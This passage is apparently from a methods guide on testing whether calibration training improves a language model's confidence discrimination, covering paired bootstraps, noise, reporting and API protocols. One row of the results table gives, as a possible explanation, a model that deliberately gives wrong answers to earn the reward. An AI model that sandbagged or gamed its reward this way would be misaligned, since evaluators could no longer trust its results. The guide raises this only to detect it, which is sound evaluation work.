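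3. Compute both AUROCs and subtract.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

The benefit depends on how closely the two AUROCs rise and fall together from one sample of questions to the next. For a correlation *r* between them, the variance of the difference shrinks by a factor of about 1 − *r*. These figures assume 60% accuracy and a true rise from 0.70 to 0.72:

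| Correlation | Standard error with 1,000 questions | Gain that 1,000 questions would detect 80% of the time | Questions needed to detect 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate questions) | 0.023 | 0.064 | 10,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 5,100 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 1,000 |

Planning on a high correlation would be optimistic. Steyvers and colleagues used a paired bootstrap on about 2,560 test questions, and their interval for GPT-4.1-mini's gain was 0.17 ± 0.03. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives roughly ± 0.033 if the two models had answered separate sets of questions, so pairing seems to have narrowed the interval only slightly. The starting model's stated confidence was barely informative on two of the three datasets, so the trained model's ranking had little to correlate with.

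The manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, has an example in which using the same cases for both tests has a similarly modest benefit. Detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 takes 399 shared cases when the two tests' scores have a rank correlation of 0.4, compared with about 510 cases per test, by the Hanley–McNeil formula, when the cases are separate. A small pilot run is the best way to estimate the correlation before choosing the number of questions.

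Standard software for paired AUROCs doesn't quite fit this experiment. By default, the R package *pROC* keeps the numbers of positive and negative cases fixed in each bootstrap sample. But one model can answer a question correctly while the other gets it wrong, so the questions don't split into the same right and wrong groups for both models. Resampling whole questions, with both models' answers kept together, avoids this problem.

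The standard tools do work for step 7, where both models rate the same graded answers. DeLong's test is another option. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that this test estimates how the two AUROCs vary together and divides their difference by its standard error, so it needs no resampling.

### Noise from sampling and training

A model's answer to a question can change from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of accuracy, prediction noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the difference between two models typically had to be 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing the problems and averaging over many answers reduced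 this to between 2 and 4 points.

The same approach should help with AUROC, although the size of the benefit may differ. Researchers can run each model several times, compute an AUROC for each run and average the results. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that when question difficulty is evenly spread, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of a single model's estimated accuracy, and that no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it. He also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the remaining noise.

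A bootstrap must keep all the answers to a question together, because they aren't independent. It must also keep together questions about a shared passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. It also describes a useful check, comparing two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so an analysis that regularly finds a gain is faulty.

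Results vary between training runs, and a bootstrap over questions alone doesn't measure that variation. Suppose five training runs with different seeds change AUROC by 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. The average gain is 0.02, but the 95% interval based on the five runs extends from −0.01 to 0.05. The full uncertainty is larger because all five runs share the same test questions. A bootstrap that resamples both runs and questions would include both sources of uncertainty.

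When researchers test many datasets and measures, some will improve by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction for this. With eight comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they left out of the paper.

A claim that discrimination did not improve also needs evidence. A measured change of 0.00 ± 0.045 is compatible with a gain of 0.04. The whole interval has to fall within limits chosen in advance, such as −0.02 to 0.02, to support a claim of no meaningful change. This takes roughly as many questions as detecting a gain of 0.02.

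### What different results would mean

| Result after training | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC flat, ECE lower | The model relabeled its confidence, like Model B | Whether the interval for AUROC rules out a gain that matters |
| AUROC higher, but no better than the starting model's internal signal | The model reports more of what it already encoded | Questions on which the internal signal fails |
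| AUROC higher on pooled data only | The model tells easy datasets from hard ones | AUROC within each subject |
| Abstention higher, selective risk unchanged | The model declines questions at random, like Model D | Whether forced accuracy also fell, which could hide useful abstentions |
| Abstention and selective risk both improve, but not at matched coverage | The model moved along its existing curve | Other levels of coverage, in case the curves cross |
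| AUROC higher while accuracy collapses | New errors are easy to spot, or the model gives wrong answers on purpose to earn the reward | Both models' ratings of the same answers |
| AUROC equally higher in the shuffled-label copy | The format or the changed answers caused the gain | How often each copy states low confidence |
| AUROC higher within datasets and on unseen subjects, above the internal signal, with steady accuracy | Discrimination improved | Whether another model trained on the same grades does as well |

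Real results will often fit more than one row. For example, a model might improve its ranking slightly while also becoming much less confident. The remapped Brier scores and the matched-coverage comparison then show how much of the improvement remains after removing the effect of lower confidence.

The second row is the easiest to miss, because many studies record only stated confidence.

### What a paper should publish

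The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row for each combination of model, training run and question, and columns for the dataset, the grade of the forced answer, the stated confidence and whether the model abstained when allowed to. Readers can compute nearly every measure in the table from this file, including the paired intervals. Steyvers and colleagues posted their models' responses in a public repository, so this is practical.

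If that isn't possible, most of the analysis could be done from a small table for each dataset, listing how many right and wrong answers each model gave at each confidence value in the forced-answer pass. Those counts are enough to compute AUROC, the risk–coverage curve, ECE and all three terms of the Brier score. For a model that expresses uncertainty only by abstaining, the table needs just four counts: right and wrong answers among the questions it answered, and right and wrong forced answers among those it declined.

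Readers also need a few facts that the counts can't supply:

- the AUROC of at least one internal signal from the starting model, on the same questions
- the number of training runs and the result of each
- the exact prompts, including the one that forces an answer
- the share of responses that the researchers couldn't read or grade, for each model

Excluding unreadable responses can distort a comparison between models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues excluded about 6.5% of responses for problems such as empty outputs and endless repetition. Of the 51,951 questions in their test set, one model had usable responses to 50,792 and another to only 44,409. If a model tends to give unreadable responses to questions it would get wrong, dropping those responses raises its accuracy and may change its AUROC. Researchers can run a paired comparison on only the questions where both models gave readable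 responses, then repeat the analysis counting unreadable responses as wrong answers with zero confidence.

### The cheapest version through an API

Prompt access to two versions of a model is enough to run the main comparison. About 1,000 questions are enough to begin. Each version must answer every question once and give a confidence from 0 to 100, which takes about 2,000 calls in total. The questions should come from datasets where the models get between 30% and 70% right, so that both right and wrong answers are common. It is safe to choose whole datasets this way, but choosing individual questions by how the models answered them would distort the comparison.

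AUROC, remapped Brier scores and paired intervals can be computed without further model calls. A second pass that allows abstention adds 2,000 calls and measures the newer version's coverage for the matched comparison. If the two versions' accuracy differs by more than a few points, having each version rate both sets of answers is also worthwhile.

Measuring the internal signal is the most expensive part, unless the API returns token probabilities, in which case getting the older version's answer probabilities takes no extra calls. Otherwise, drawing ten more samples for each of 500 random questions adds 5,000 calls and gives a usable measure of agreement. A test of this size will usually miss gains smaller than about 0.05, so it is better for checking a large claimed improvement than for ruling out a small one.

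Comparing two released versions of a model can't isolate the effect of calibration training, because the developer may have changed many other things too. Fine-tuning a model through an API avoids this problem. Steyvers and colleagues trained and tested both of their models entirely through commercial APIs, with at most 2,000 training examples from each dataset. At that scale, adding a copy trained on shuffled labels requires only one more fine-tuning run and another 1,000 test calls.
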